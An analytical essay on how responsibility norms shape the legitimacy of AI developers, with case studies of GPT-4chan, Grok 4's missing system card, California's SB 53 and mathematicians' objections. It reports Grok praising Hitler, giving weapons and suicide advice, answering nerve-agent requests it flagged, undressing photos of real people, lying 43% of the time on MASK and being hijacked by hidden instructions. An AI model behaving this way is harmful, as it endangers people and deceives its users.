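# How norms of responsibility shape which AI developers and capabilities are seen as legitimate

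## Legitimacy, norms and how to tell when one is at work

A government, company or practice has legitimacy when people think it is proper and entitled to continue. Sociologists used the idea to explain why people obey rulers who could never coerce all of them at once. Organisational researchers later used it to explain why customers, recruits and officials deal with some firms and avoid others that offer much the same thing.

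Companies that build artificial intelligence need legitimacy too. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general ability, relies on researchers who agree to work there, professions that accept its products, a public that uses them and governments that could shut it down. Each of these groups is an audience because it can withhold acceptance that the developer needs.

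Audiences judge developers partly by norms of responsibility, which are shared expectations about what a careful developer does or refuses to do. Approval and disapproval sustain these norms. When a developer breaks one, an audience may respond with a sanction, such as public censure, a refused job or contract, withdrawn access, or regulation. Most of these norms concern how a company behaves, but sometimes people object to an ability itself and think worse of any company that has it or tries to get it, however careful the company is. Poison gas came to be seen this way, and campaigners want some AI abilities to be seen the same way.

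### Accepted, or deserving to be

The word "legitimacy" is used in asking both why people accept a given power over them and whether they should. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025), an essay in political philosophy, treats the first question as mainly a matter for social science and the second as mainly a matter for philosophy. Max Weber, the German sociologist behind the descriptive use of the word, called a regime legitimate when its members believe in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he traced that belief to tradition, faith in a leader, or trust in the legality of the rules. Philosophers such as John Rawls apply a stricter test, whether the exercise of power has a sound justification, which a regime can fail even if its subjects adore it.

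Perceived legitimacy is an audience's belief that an actor or activity is proper and entitled to continue. Justified legitimacy is whether the actor deserves that belief, an ethical question that opinion polls can't settle. A careless company with a well-liked product may be seen as legitimate without deserving it, and a careful company may deserve legitimacy that the public doesn't grant. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, takes social media as the precedent. Platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public kept asking why a handful of firms should set the rules. Abiri expects the same of AI, and thinks even a perfectly benevolent system could face a legitimacy crisis.

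The political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber's definition of legitimacy. He argued that a power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, and that their merely believing that it is legitimate is not enough. An observer can check this without settling the ethical questions. If customers trust a developer because they think it tests its models thoroughly, and it does not, their trust is mistaken by their own standards. The check is only as good as those standards, though, and they can be bad.

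### Three grounds for acceptance

Most researchers on organisations cite the sociologist Mark Suchman's 1995 definition of legitimacy as "a generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" under some shared system of norms, values, beliefs and definitions. Because the perception is generalized, a user who curses a chatbot over one wrong answer has not yet judged the company's right to operate. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review of the field that Suchman co-wrote, left out "desirable" because the word blurs legitimacy with reputation and status. People can dislike a company and still think it has a right to exist.

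Suchman distinguished pragmatic, moral and cognitive legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy, as Reinecke and Bommel summarise it, comes from audiences that calculate what they stand to gain. A software firm that accepts an AI developer because the developer's coding model saves money grants it pragmatic legitimacy, and will probably stop when a cheaper model arrives. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the activity is right by the audience's values. An engineer who turns down a well-paid job because the company releases models recklessly denies it moral legitimacy, but may still use its products.

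Cognitive legitimacy is harder to notice because it consists in people placing an organisation in a familiar category and taking it for granted. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls the written principles on which it trains them a "constitution". *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) interprets the name as a clear bid for trust that draws on people's existing acceptance of constitutions. Anthropic may simply have thought the word suited a founding document, but the name could have this effect on an audience whatever the motive. Abiri examines Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about posts, and concludes that such imitation can make the way a company uses its power more acceptable without explaining why the company should have that power.

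Organizations lose money when they lose legitimacy. Deephouse and colleagues point out that many people who happily buy a state lottery ticket would never bet with a bookmaker, even at much better odds. British Columbia decided to give access to its timber only to contractors who could show that they and their subcontractors met acceptable safety standards.

The same review revives a distinction that Hirsch and Andrews drew in 1984. In a performance challenge, critics accept an organisation's mission but accuse it of carrying it out badly. In a value challenge, they object to the mission itself, however well the organisation carries it out. An AI company can answer a performance challenge with better testing, but it is much less clear what would answer a value challenge, short of giving up the project.

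### A test for a social norm

Similar behavior does not prove that a norm is causing it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri proposed a way to tell in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to a given type of situation, and if they prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough other people think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people comply only if they also think the others may punish them for breaking it.

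The preference is conditional, which suggests asking anyone who follows a rule whether they would still want to if they learned that the others had stopped or no longer cared. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whatever her neighbours do, but she would not ask for pay in proportion to education if she expected her colleagues to go by seniority.

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model, reporting how it tested the model and what risks it found. Cards take staff time, can delay a launch, and give critics a list of weaknesses. Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to model situations like this. If two players cooperate, they get 3 each; if neither does, they get 1 each; if only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 4. A developer that cares only about the payoffs skips the card, because it then gets 4 instead of 3 if the other developer publishes one, and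 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't.

A developer that follows a norm ranks the outcomes differently. It most prefers that both developers publish, then that neither does, then that only its rival does, and it least prefers to publish alone. So its best move is to publish if it expects its rival to publish, and to skip publishing otherwise. The norm has turned a game with one sensible move into a game with two stable outcomes, in which everyone publishes or no one does. A single conspicuous omission can therefore do disproportionate damage, because it changes what the others expect.

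Custom or law could also lead companies to publish system cards. A company may publish out of habit, because its engineers find the card a handy record and large customers ask for it, and it would continue even if every rival stopped. In *Norms in the Wild*, the later book discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bicchieri calls a pattern that grows out of many such separate choices a custom. If a statute requires the card, the company publishes because a regulator can fine it. Rivals' lapses then change little as long as the law is enforced, and repeal could end the practice. Only a social norm makes the company's willingness to publish depend on what it thinks other developers do and what researchers, customers or its own staff think it should do.

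While everyone complies, an outsider cannot tell these apart, and they mix. The same review mentions handwashing, which some people do for their own health and others partly because of what people expect. A breach is more informative. When xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025, researchers at rival companies complained, which shows that at least some people hold the normative expectation. Evidence for the conditional part would be other developers cutting back on their own cards afterwards and citing the omission as their reason.

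Bicchieri adds three complications that also apply to AI companies. People sometimes dodge a norm by avoiding the situation that triggers it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers, mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour. A developer could do something similar by calling a launch a "preview" or keeping a strong model for internal use. A norm can also persist after it loses support. Most members of a group may privately dislike a practice but say nothing, each believing the others approve, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. And some people's opinions count more than others'. In certain traditional households, the disapproval of mothers-in-law keeps young mothers from breastfeeding at birth, so a campaign that persuades only the mothers will fail. For an AI developer, the equivalent question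 is whose disapproval its leaders and staff feel.

### From campaign to habit

Bicchieri's test describes a norm at a single point in time. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, a 1998 article by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, divides the spread of norms among states into three stages.

A norm emerges when advocates, called norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of states to adopt it. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, saw the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859 and campaigned until governments agreed to treat army medics and the wounded as neutral. Advocates challenge what people already think proper, and often have to behave improperly to do it; suffragettes broke windows and refused to pay taxes. If enough states adopt the norm, it reaches a tipping point and cascades, as governments adopt it without much pressure at home because they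 want other governments' approval, want to belong, or want to think well of themselves. Finally, the norm becomes a habit that nobody debates. Professional training helps with this last stage. Doctors learn to put life first until the priority feels obvious, and people with that sort of training apply the priorities they learned when they judge an AI company.

After the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848, it took more than eighty years for twenty states to give women the vote, but about forty-eight more did so in the twenty years after 1930. Support for banning land mines spread faster. Some 60 states backed a ban by May 1997, and 124 had joined the treaty by that December. Finnemore and Sikkink infer that norms rarely tip before about a third of states adopt them, but they present this as a tentative hypothesis and admit that nobody has explained why norms tip at all.

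The one-third rule is a poor guide for an industry with only a handful of frontier developers. Finnemore and Sikkink's other criterion applies better. It treats actors as critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, as with France and Britain, which both produced land mines. For a rule against building some kind of AI, nearly every company able to build it is critical in that sense. Opposition from powerful actors does not always stop a norm, since the land mine norm spread rapidly although the United States stayed out. Margarita Petrova, who studied the treaties on land mines and cluster munitions, goes further and argues that such norms can spread because great powers oppose them.

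It is useful to look for a norm, as Finnemore and Sikkink do, in the excuses people make. When the United States explained at length why it had to keep mines in Korea, its explanation showed that it recognised a norm against them. It is also useful to follow them in separating whether a norm exists from whether behaviour changed, since otherwise one could not ask whether the norm had any effect. They warn that every norm looks good to its promoters, as racial superiority once did to those who promoted it. A norm cascade is therefore evidence of perceived legitimacy, but not of whether that legitimacy is justified.

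### Duelling, and what peers can do that law cannot

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah asked why some wrongs persist for centuries after everybody knows the arguments against them, and then collapse within a generation. Duelling is the clearest example in his book *The Honor Code*. An excerpt, *An Awkward Encounter* (Appiah, 2010), describes the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, facing the Earl of Winchilsea on Battersea Fields. According to The Independent's review of the book, no one could have imagined such a thing less than three decades later.

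No new argument against duelling had appeared in between. The church had long condemned it, Enlightenment philosophers thought it irrational, and the law forbade it. Appiah told Big Think that even Samuel Johnson thought gentlemen should duel, though he could not explain the sense in it. On Appiah's account, the honour code changed. Honour is an entitlement to respect under some code, and he calls the people who share that code an honour world. British gentlemen had once lost their peers' respect by declining a challenge, but later they lost it by issuing one, because challenges had become ridiculous. Wellington himself joined a society against duelling.

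In a lecture for the Carnegie Council, *Citizenship Within and Across Nations* (2013), Appiah explained why this kind of pressure is so strong for its cost. People in an honour world, without being paid to, respect those who keep the code and despise those who break it. He also stressed organisation, as in the Chinese societies against foot-binding, whose members promised to leave their daughters' feet unbound and to keep their sons from marrying women with bound feet. Making both promises solved a problem Bicchieri would recognise, since a family that stopped alone would have risked its daughters' chances of marrying.

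In a review of *The Honor Code*, the political theorist Sharon Krause (2011) argues that one of Appiah's examples doesn't fit his claim that honour means wanting to deserve respect as well as to receive it. Kang Youwei, the reformer at the centre of Appiah's Chinese chapter, wrote to the emperor mostly about how foreigners ridiculed the country, which Krause says shows only a concern for reputation. The distinction also matters for AI companies. A company that worries only about how it looks will respect a norm where people can see but may ignore it in internal work. A company whose researchers would be ashamed to break the norm is more likely to follow it in both, but it can be hard for outsiders to tell the two companies apart until something leaks.

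### Poison gas and who counts as civilised

Richard Price, a political scientist, wrote the standard study of how chemical weapons came to disgrace their users. He told the radio programme BackStory, in the episode *The Thin Red Line*, that the ban came before the weapon. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 outlawed shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas almost as an afterthought, because they were giving up nothing they had. Armies still used gas heavily in the First World War, but the weapon had carried a moral stigma from the outset, and governments renewed the ban in the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

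Price then traces the excuses made for using gas. Germany defended its use of gas as more humane than bayonets and shellfire. Iraq, which used it in the 1980s against Iran and against Kurdish civilians, denied everything despite abundant evidence. *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price, 2013) discusses that year's attack in Syria, which both sides in the civil war were then denying. Nobody defends gas any more, and Price concludes that no one who uses it can expect other governments to accept them as a legitimate state actor. This disapproval has become a stigma, which attaches to whoever takes part in the activity, beyond criticism of a single act.

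The label "civilised" helped excuse some uses of gas. Price notes that for decades after the First World War, governments shunned gas among themselves but quietly tolerated its use outside the industrialised world, in places they did not count as civilised. The taboo also made other killing look normal. No country had acted over about 100,000 deaths from "conventional" weapons in Syria before some 1,400 people died in the gas attack. Price still defends the taboo, arguing that without it there would have been no response at all.

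Price, writing in 2013, saw no rush of imitators. The Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* describes a later return of chemical attacks, in war, in terrorism and in assassinations by states. Price argues that a norm can survive violations, and that one should watch how violators justify themselves and how others respond. This argument could become unfalsifiable, but it does imply that the norm would be dead if governments began to admit to using gas and others did not object.

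### Conduct, use and capability

Gas also shows that a rule can apply to different things. Suppose a company could train a model able to design dangerous pathogens. A conduct rule would cover how the company builds and releases the model, such as requiring it to test the model first, guard it against theft and publish the results. A use rule would cover what people do with the model, and might allow vaccine research but forbid weapons work. A capability rule would forbid anyone to create such a model at all.

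A rule against using a weapon can come to limit its possession. The Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas but not stockpiles, yet Price told BackStory that the ban also limited the capability. American officers who asked for money for chemical weapons got little, because President Roosevelt's view was that the country was not supposed to use them. They felt unready, which gave them one more reason not to start using gas. The Germans also thought they were unready. The later Chemical Weapons Convention bans possession outright, and after the 2013 attack Syria had to join it and agree to give up its arsenal.

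To tell whether a norm of responsibility is influencing a dispute over AI, and what kind of norm it is, one has to ask five questions.

1. Who is judging: other researchers, another profession, the public or a government?
2. By what rule? Critics often state one rule and apply another.
3. With what sanction, and did it cost the developer anything?
4. Did behaviour change, and can law, expense or commercial advantage explain the change just as well?
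5. Does the rule attach to conduct, to use or to the capability?

Whether the critics are entitled to cast blame is a separate matter from all five.

A capability has become a mark of illegitimate conduct when merely having it or pursuing it counts against a developer, whatever its safeguards. The best evidence would be an audience that agrees the safeguards are good and objects anyway. Companies usually announce new capabilities proudly, with benchmark scores, so if they began to deny having one, or to explain it away as the United States did its mines, that would also suggest it had come to be seen as illegitimate. So would penalties for individuals, such as researchers whose work on the capability hurt their job prospects elsewhere. Other developers would also have to share the view, including rivals who could profit from the capability.

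Abstaining from a capability is weak evidence of a norm, since the delegates at the 1899 Hague Conference gave up a weapon none of their countries had. If a company lifts a restriction once it has better monitoring, that suggests a norm about how the capability is used. If critics stop objecting when a company or government they like has the same capability, their objection was about who had it.

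## Censure by other researchers: GPT-4chan in 2022 and Grok 4 in 2025

Other researchers are often the first to notice that an AI developer has been careless, but they have little formal power to do anything about it. AI has no equivalent of a medical board, which can take away a doctor's licence, so researchers who disapprove of a colleague's work mostly write posts and sign letters, hoping to reach someone who can cut off access. In June 2022 they condemned GPT-4chan, a model that one man had trained for a YouTube video, and in July 2025 they condemned xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over Grok 4, one of the strongest models in the world.

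### A language model trained on 4chan

Yannic Kilcher was chief technology officer of the startup DeepJudge, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, but AI researchers knew him better for his videos explaining their papers. On June 3, 2022, he posted a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-J, a language model that anyone could download, on more than three years of posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. He then let bots running the model post on /pol/ as if they were people. Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student, reports in The Gradient (2022) that the bots wrote over 30,000 posts in a few days, half of them within 24 hours.

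Kilcher also put the trained model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, with a page where anyone could try it. Although his own bots had already been on a public forum for days, he warned in the model card that the model was very likely to produce hate speech and strongly recommended that nobody deploy it in the real world without strict limits.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, alerted Hugging Face on the day the video came out, and wrote soon afterwards that the experiment would never pass an ethics board for research on human subjects. Arthur Holland Michel, a writer on AI quoted by Fortune (2022), described a user who prompted the model with a harmless tweet and got a racial slur back. Hugging Face first restricted access with a feature its staff rushed out for the purpose, and soon disabled the model. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times,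 and several had posted copies elsewhere.

Kilcher defended himself by asking his critics for "an actual, concrete instance" of harm, or a likely one that older models or a simple text-matching script could not also cause. Anna Rogers, another researcher, compared the effect of such posts on readers to passive smoking, and someone else imagined a polluter who demands to see the one lung cancer his own smoke has caused. These comparisons answer the demand for a concrete instance, since a harm spread thinly over many people may be real even if nobody can identify a victim, but they don't address whether older models could cause the same harm. On that point, Kurenkov argued that Kilcher had spared would-be propagandists several steps by fine-tuning the model and publishing code for running it on a server, and he found it hard to believe that 1,400 academics had wanted it for research. The effort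 saved may still have been small, as Kilcher maintained, but nobody measured it.

Kilcher also argued that he had learned something from the model, because it scored slightly better than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Kurenkov pointed out that all these models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so fine-tuning on gibberish might also have raised the score.

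### What Liang and Reich condemned, and what they allowed

On June 21 Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Rob Reich, a political scientist there, circulated a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. They acknowledged that AI researchers "currently lack community norms" for developing and releasing such models responsibly, but argued that members of the field should still condemn clearly irresponsible practices. The statement makes more sense as an attempt to create a norm than as a response to someone breaking one, since the norm did not exist yet. Liang and Reich were acting as what Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, and had picked a case they thought no reasonable person could defend.

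They objected to how Kilcher used the model, and allowed that someone might have a good reason to train one on toxic speech, for instance to detect it. They thought his deployment failed "any test of reasonableness" because he had bots post tens of thousands of hateful messages, without saying they were bots, on a board linked to white-supremacist violence such as the previous month's mass shooting in Buffalo. Researchers had been generating hate speech with language models for some time. Kurenkov lists four such projects, all meant to improve detection, and none of them released a model trained to generate hate speech.

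This objection also does not require proof of a concrete harm, which Kilcher demanded. Someone who thinks the posts changed nobody's mind can still object that he deceived people and experimented on them without their consent.

By July 5 the statement had 360 signatories. AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* lists OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and Meta among their employers. Some people objected that hundreds of researchers had piled onto one individual, and the objection has some force. Many of the signatories worked for companies whose products reached far more people than /pol/ does, and Kilcher had only his own channel to answer them with. Liang and Reich, however, criticized only his actions. Kilcher's critic Oakden-Rayner also received a stream of transphobic messages, which Kilcher condemned.

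Hugging Face had already disabled the model, the only material sanction, before the letter came out. Commenters on Hacker News and Reddit's machine-learning forum mostly liked the project, and the video quickly became Kilcher's fifth most watched, though he earned nothing directly from it because he had not turned on advertising. The lasting change was at Hugging Face, which could now restrict access to sensitive models. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, admitted that Kilcher had consulted the company before the release and that it should probably have asked him to wait.

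### Grok 4 without a system card

Three years later, researchers could cite norms that they had said were missing in 2022. When xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 without a system card, Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" and a break with "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs". xAI had also broken a promise. Nolan (2025) notes in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that the company had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, which included disclosing models' capabilities and being open about risk assessments. In February 2025 it published a draft risk framework and promised an update within three months, but missed that deadline.

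Days before Grok 4's launch, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor on leave at OpenAI, wrote that this was "the smallest problem". In a thread reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #125*, he complained that xAI had released no information about safety tests, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all published at least a card with some evaluations. He also wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, and that its new "companion" characters amplified the worst existing problems with emotional dependence on chatbots. Barak said that he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor, that he respected xAI's engineers, and that he did not want Grok to fail.

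Marks was more open about his own side's faults. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI*, he wrote that the release practices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "have issues", but that these companies "at least do something, anything" to assess safety before release and document the results. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*, mentions only Google and OpenAI here, omitting Anthropic, where Marks works. OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1, on the ground that it was not a frontier model, and Google had taken months to publish a safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That summer, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index judged every major company's safety strategy inadequate. Other developers were thus already following the practice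 unevenly when xAI broke with it, and the critics' complaint was essentially that xAI had published no safety documents while its competitors published late or incomplete ones.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied to Marks that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, Marks overreached on one point, the claim that xAI had done nothing to assess the model. But Hendrycks gave no results, so the testing could not reassure outsiders. An anonymous tester reported that the model would identify a request for nerve agent instructions as dangerous and illegal, and then answer it at length.

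In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Sarah Constantin wrote that either xAI had been careless, or nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will never call itself MechaHitler, or both. Customers and critics can punish carelessness. But if no company has solved the problem, xAI was partly unlucky and deserves less blame. The missing card was careless, because publishing one doesn't depend on solving that problem.

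xAI did not respond to questions from Fortune or TechCrunch. It apologised for the "horrific behavior" of the earlier Grok, and explained two faults in the new one. Asked its surname, Grok 4 had searched the web and found the MechaHitler joke, and asked its opinion, it had looked up what Musk or xAI thought. xAI changed the instructions it gives the model and posted the new text publicly.

On August 20, six weeks after the launch, xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). xAI was most concerned about biology, where the model far outperformed human experts. Two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 22.1% for the experts. xAI described its filters against requests for help with biological weapons and judged the overall risk of misuse to be low. The scores support the critics' view of why the delay mattered, because xAI had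 been selling the model for six weeks without disclosing such results outside the company.

It is unclear whether the censure led xAI to publish the card. Embarrassment may have sped up publication, but the company had other reasons. It had already promised a framework, and the European Union's transparency duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply on August 2. xAI noted in the card that it covered versions available to customers "including in the EU".

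AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized the risk framework that xAI published with Grok 4's model card. xAI's misalignment criterion for releasing a model was a lying rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 met the criterion with a rate of 43%.

### Later cards, undressed photographs and loyal customers

xAI went on publishing. It produced xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that November, and the next April xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for which it had let outside testers examine an early version and had run an alignment audit with a tool adapted from one of Anthropic's. Some of the results were unflattering. On AgentDojo, which measures how often hidden instructions can hijack a model, attacks succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4 the previous summer. The two tests may have used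 different safeguards, so the real decline could be smaller. Still, a reader with both cards can spot the jump and ask about it, and that is what critics wanted cards for.

The worst scandal came between those two cards, around the new year of 2026, when X users discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them look undressed, and post the results publicly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and regulators in Britain and California opened investigations. Within about two weeks, X announced that it had stopped Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. On January 22, Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated Grok's risk "Unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), partly because of poor age checks and failing content moderation.

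Only weeks earlier, xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 had described filters that block requests for child sexual abuse material. But the card was for the language model, and the pictures came from a separate image tool, so the description may have been accurate but irrelevant. The norm the researchers had defended in July was about documentation, and a company can satisfy it and still release something awful.

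Few organisations stopped doing business with xAI. The Pentagon gave xAI a contract in July 2025, in the same week as Barak's thread, and in January 2026, at the height of the image scandal, defense secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would go onto the department's networks. Microsoft's *Grok 4* states that the company's own evaluations found the model "less aligned" than the others it sells directly, with a higher risk of harmful output, but Microsoft still offers it in its catalogue. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.6* lists that model as generally available from August 2026.

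SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business now operates as SpaceXAI. According to the filing for SpaceX's stock-market listing, quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use SpaceX's data centres. Anthropic, Marks's employer, had thus become a huge customer of the company he called reckless. By then, Anthropic did not consider xAI's conduct bad enough to rule it out as a business partner, though renting computers from a firm isn't an endorsement of its chatbot, and either side can end the deal at 90 days' notice.

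### Why Hugging Face could do what xAI's critics could not

Researchers got their way with Kilcher but failed with xAI. Kilcher was small and xAI was big, which mattered mainly because of what each depended on. Kilcher distributed his model through Hugging Face, a company whose users were other AI developers and whose own reputation was at stake. Hugging Face could disable the model with almost no loss to itself, and did so within days. xAI owned its data centres and its app, and its sister company owned the social network on which Grok posted. The outside firms that could have cut xAI off, such as cloud providers, earned money from carrying it.

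Other audiences judged Grok 4 by different standards. The newsletter Interconnects called it the leading public model on a wide range of benchmarks, but also said that no AI product since ChatGPT's release had raised more serious behavioural and cultural concerns. Customers who wanted the best scores could accept both statements and still buy it. In Suchman's terms, xAI kept its pragmatic legitimacy with these customers while researchers withheld moral legitimacy. Some members of the public rejected the critics outright, and one accused Barak of standing for the terminal rot of western civilisation.

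Barak and Marks also did not ask colleagues to refuse jobs at xAI, the one sanction entirely within researchers' control, even though skilled staff are among the few things xAI could not build for itself. The events that did change Grok quickly also suggest that sanctions can be effective. In January 2026 two governments blocked it and others threatened to act, and X restricted the image tool within a fortnight.

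### From custom to statute

Before 2025, American developers were not required to publish safety reports, though several companies had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would do so for their most powerful models. The Verge, in an article about Grok 4, said people in the industry typically regarded such reports as a bare minimum. According to TechCrunch, advocates of legislation argued that most companies already published this information, but evidently not all did so consistently, and a law would require every company to do what the better ones already did. TechCrunch suggested that xAI's conduct might strengthen their case.

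California's governor signed one such bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A developer releasing a new frontier model must now publish the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the company. The largest developers must add a summary of how they assessed catastrophic risks and how far outsiders took part, and must publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), companies with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (California allows 15 days), or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

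xAI's documents show the influence of SB 53. The Grok 4 card of August 2025 doesn't list supported languages or intended uses. The Grok 4.20 card of April 2026 has a section with headings for languages, output modalities, and intended uses and restrictions, and gives an address for inquiries. xAI had also renamed its risk framework the "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", close to the statute's own term. Nobody on social media had shamed xAI for failing to list Grok's languages, so the law is by far the most likely explanation for that section of the card.

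A legal duty also makes a company's promises harder to drop. In the week the governor signed SB 53, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had published its safety policy in August and then violated it by releasing the coding model Grok Code Fast 1. This was an embarrassment at the time, but under SB 53 a large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law. The statute also protects whistleblowers, which matters for a norm about testing because the people who know whether a company did its tests work for the company.

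But requiring companies to follow their own frameworks rewards them for promising little. A developer that promises to withhold any model that fails a demanding test can be fined for a lapse, while one whose limit is lying half the time is much less likely to be. A thorough card also tells readers less about the company that wrote it than it did when publication was voluntary. And a fine of $1 million is small here, since at the agreed rate Anthropic's rent alone would cover it in about thirty-five minutes.

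The law also doesn't specify a model card's main purpose. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* describes its primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published that August, also puts capabilities first, with about twenty pages of benchmark scores before the first safety test. SpaceXAI adds that it never silently switches users to a weaker model. This looks like a criticism of Anthropic, whose Claude Fable 5 appears in the charts "with fallback" because it hands some risky requests to a less capable model, and it presents the absence of such a safeguard as a selling point. The following month, though, the headline of Deutscher (2026), *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, put the safety work next to the new features, so the company may see some commercial value in both.

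The law has not settled the question of timing either. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that Grok 4.5 went on sale on July 9, 2026, a year to the day after Grok 4, with no model card. SpaceXAI did publish one, so either it came late or Park missed it. xAI's late card in 2025 drew some angry posts, but by 2026 failing to publish the required information by launch day was a matter for California's attorney general.

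Much of what researchers have objected to lies outside both statutes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. That definition excludes Barak's complaint about companions that foster emotional dependence, the photographs edited to undress people, and nearly everything about GPT-4chan. Neither state would require a safety framework from a lone developer in Kilcher's position, and the main obstacles to another such release are still the disapproval of colleagues and the judgement of whoever hosts the file.

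## Mathematicians' objection to AI companies solving famous problems

In 2026 AI companies began settling open questions in mathematics. Unlike the researchers who condemned Kilcher and xAI, mathematicians were judging people outside their own field, and they did so by customs much older than the companies. Under these customs, the author of a paper takes credit for it and is responsible for its mistakes, and other people must be able to check the argument without secret knowledge or equipment. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) put these customs in writing that June, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The declaration advises mathematicians to consider whether a developer respects such values before using its tools, which amounts to a mild threat of boycott.

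They also explained why AI companies are so interested in mathematics. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A company can therefore give a model any number of problems, mark its answers without paying anyone, and train it on the results, hoping to improve its general reasoning. Solving problems is also good publicity. Michael Harris, one of the Leiden authors, says in The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) that the main labs are using mathematics to attract investment.

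On September 8 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations for flowing fluids and one of seven problems that each carried a $1 million prize. Thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also used AI to study similar equations, and they published their results a few hours before OpenAI's announcement. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI turned to the problem once people had begun talking about the pair's project, and then copied its unusual method. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

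### Why a solution is only a proxy

Three days later, Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* a declaration signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. The medallists grant that language models can now solve major open problems in many areas. They object to companies using such problems as a benchmark for comparing models, because companies seek solutions rather than the understanding mathematicians want.

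The mathematicians argue that, in the past, a person who solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea. Others then discussed the idea, simplified it and connected it with older work, until a textbook could teach it to students. The mathematicians say the solution mattered mostly as a sign that this process had begun. If models produce solutions faster than people can digest them, the number of solved problems no longer measures how much anyone understands. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, said that being airdropped on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it.

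In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), himself a Fields medallist, nevertheless illustrates the letter's point well. At about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but while looking at the gaps between cubes he noticed that repeatedly taking the gaps between gaps always ends in a constant. For 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125, the gaps are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are all 6. When he later learned about polynomials in class, he understood them much better because he had already played with them.

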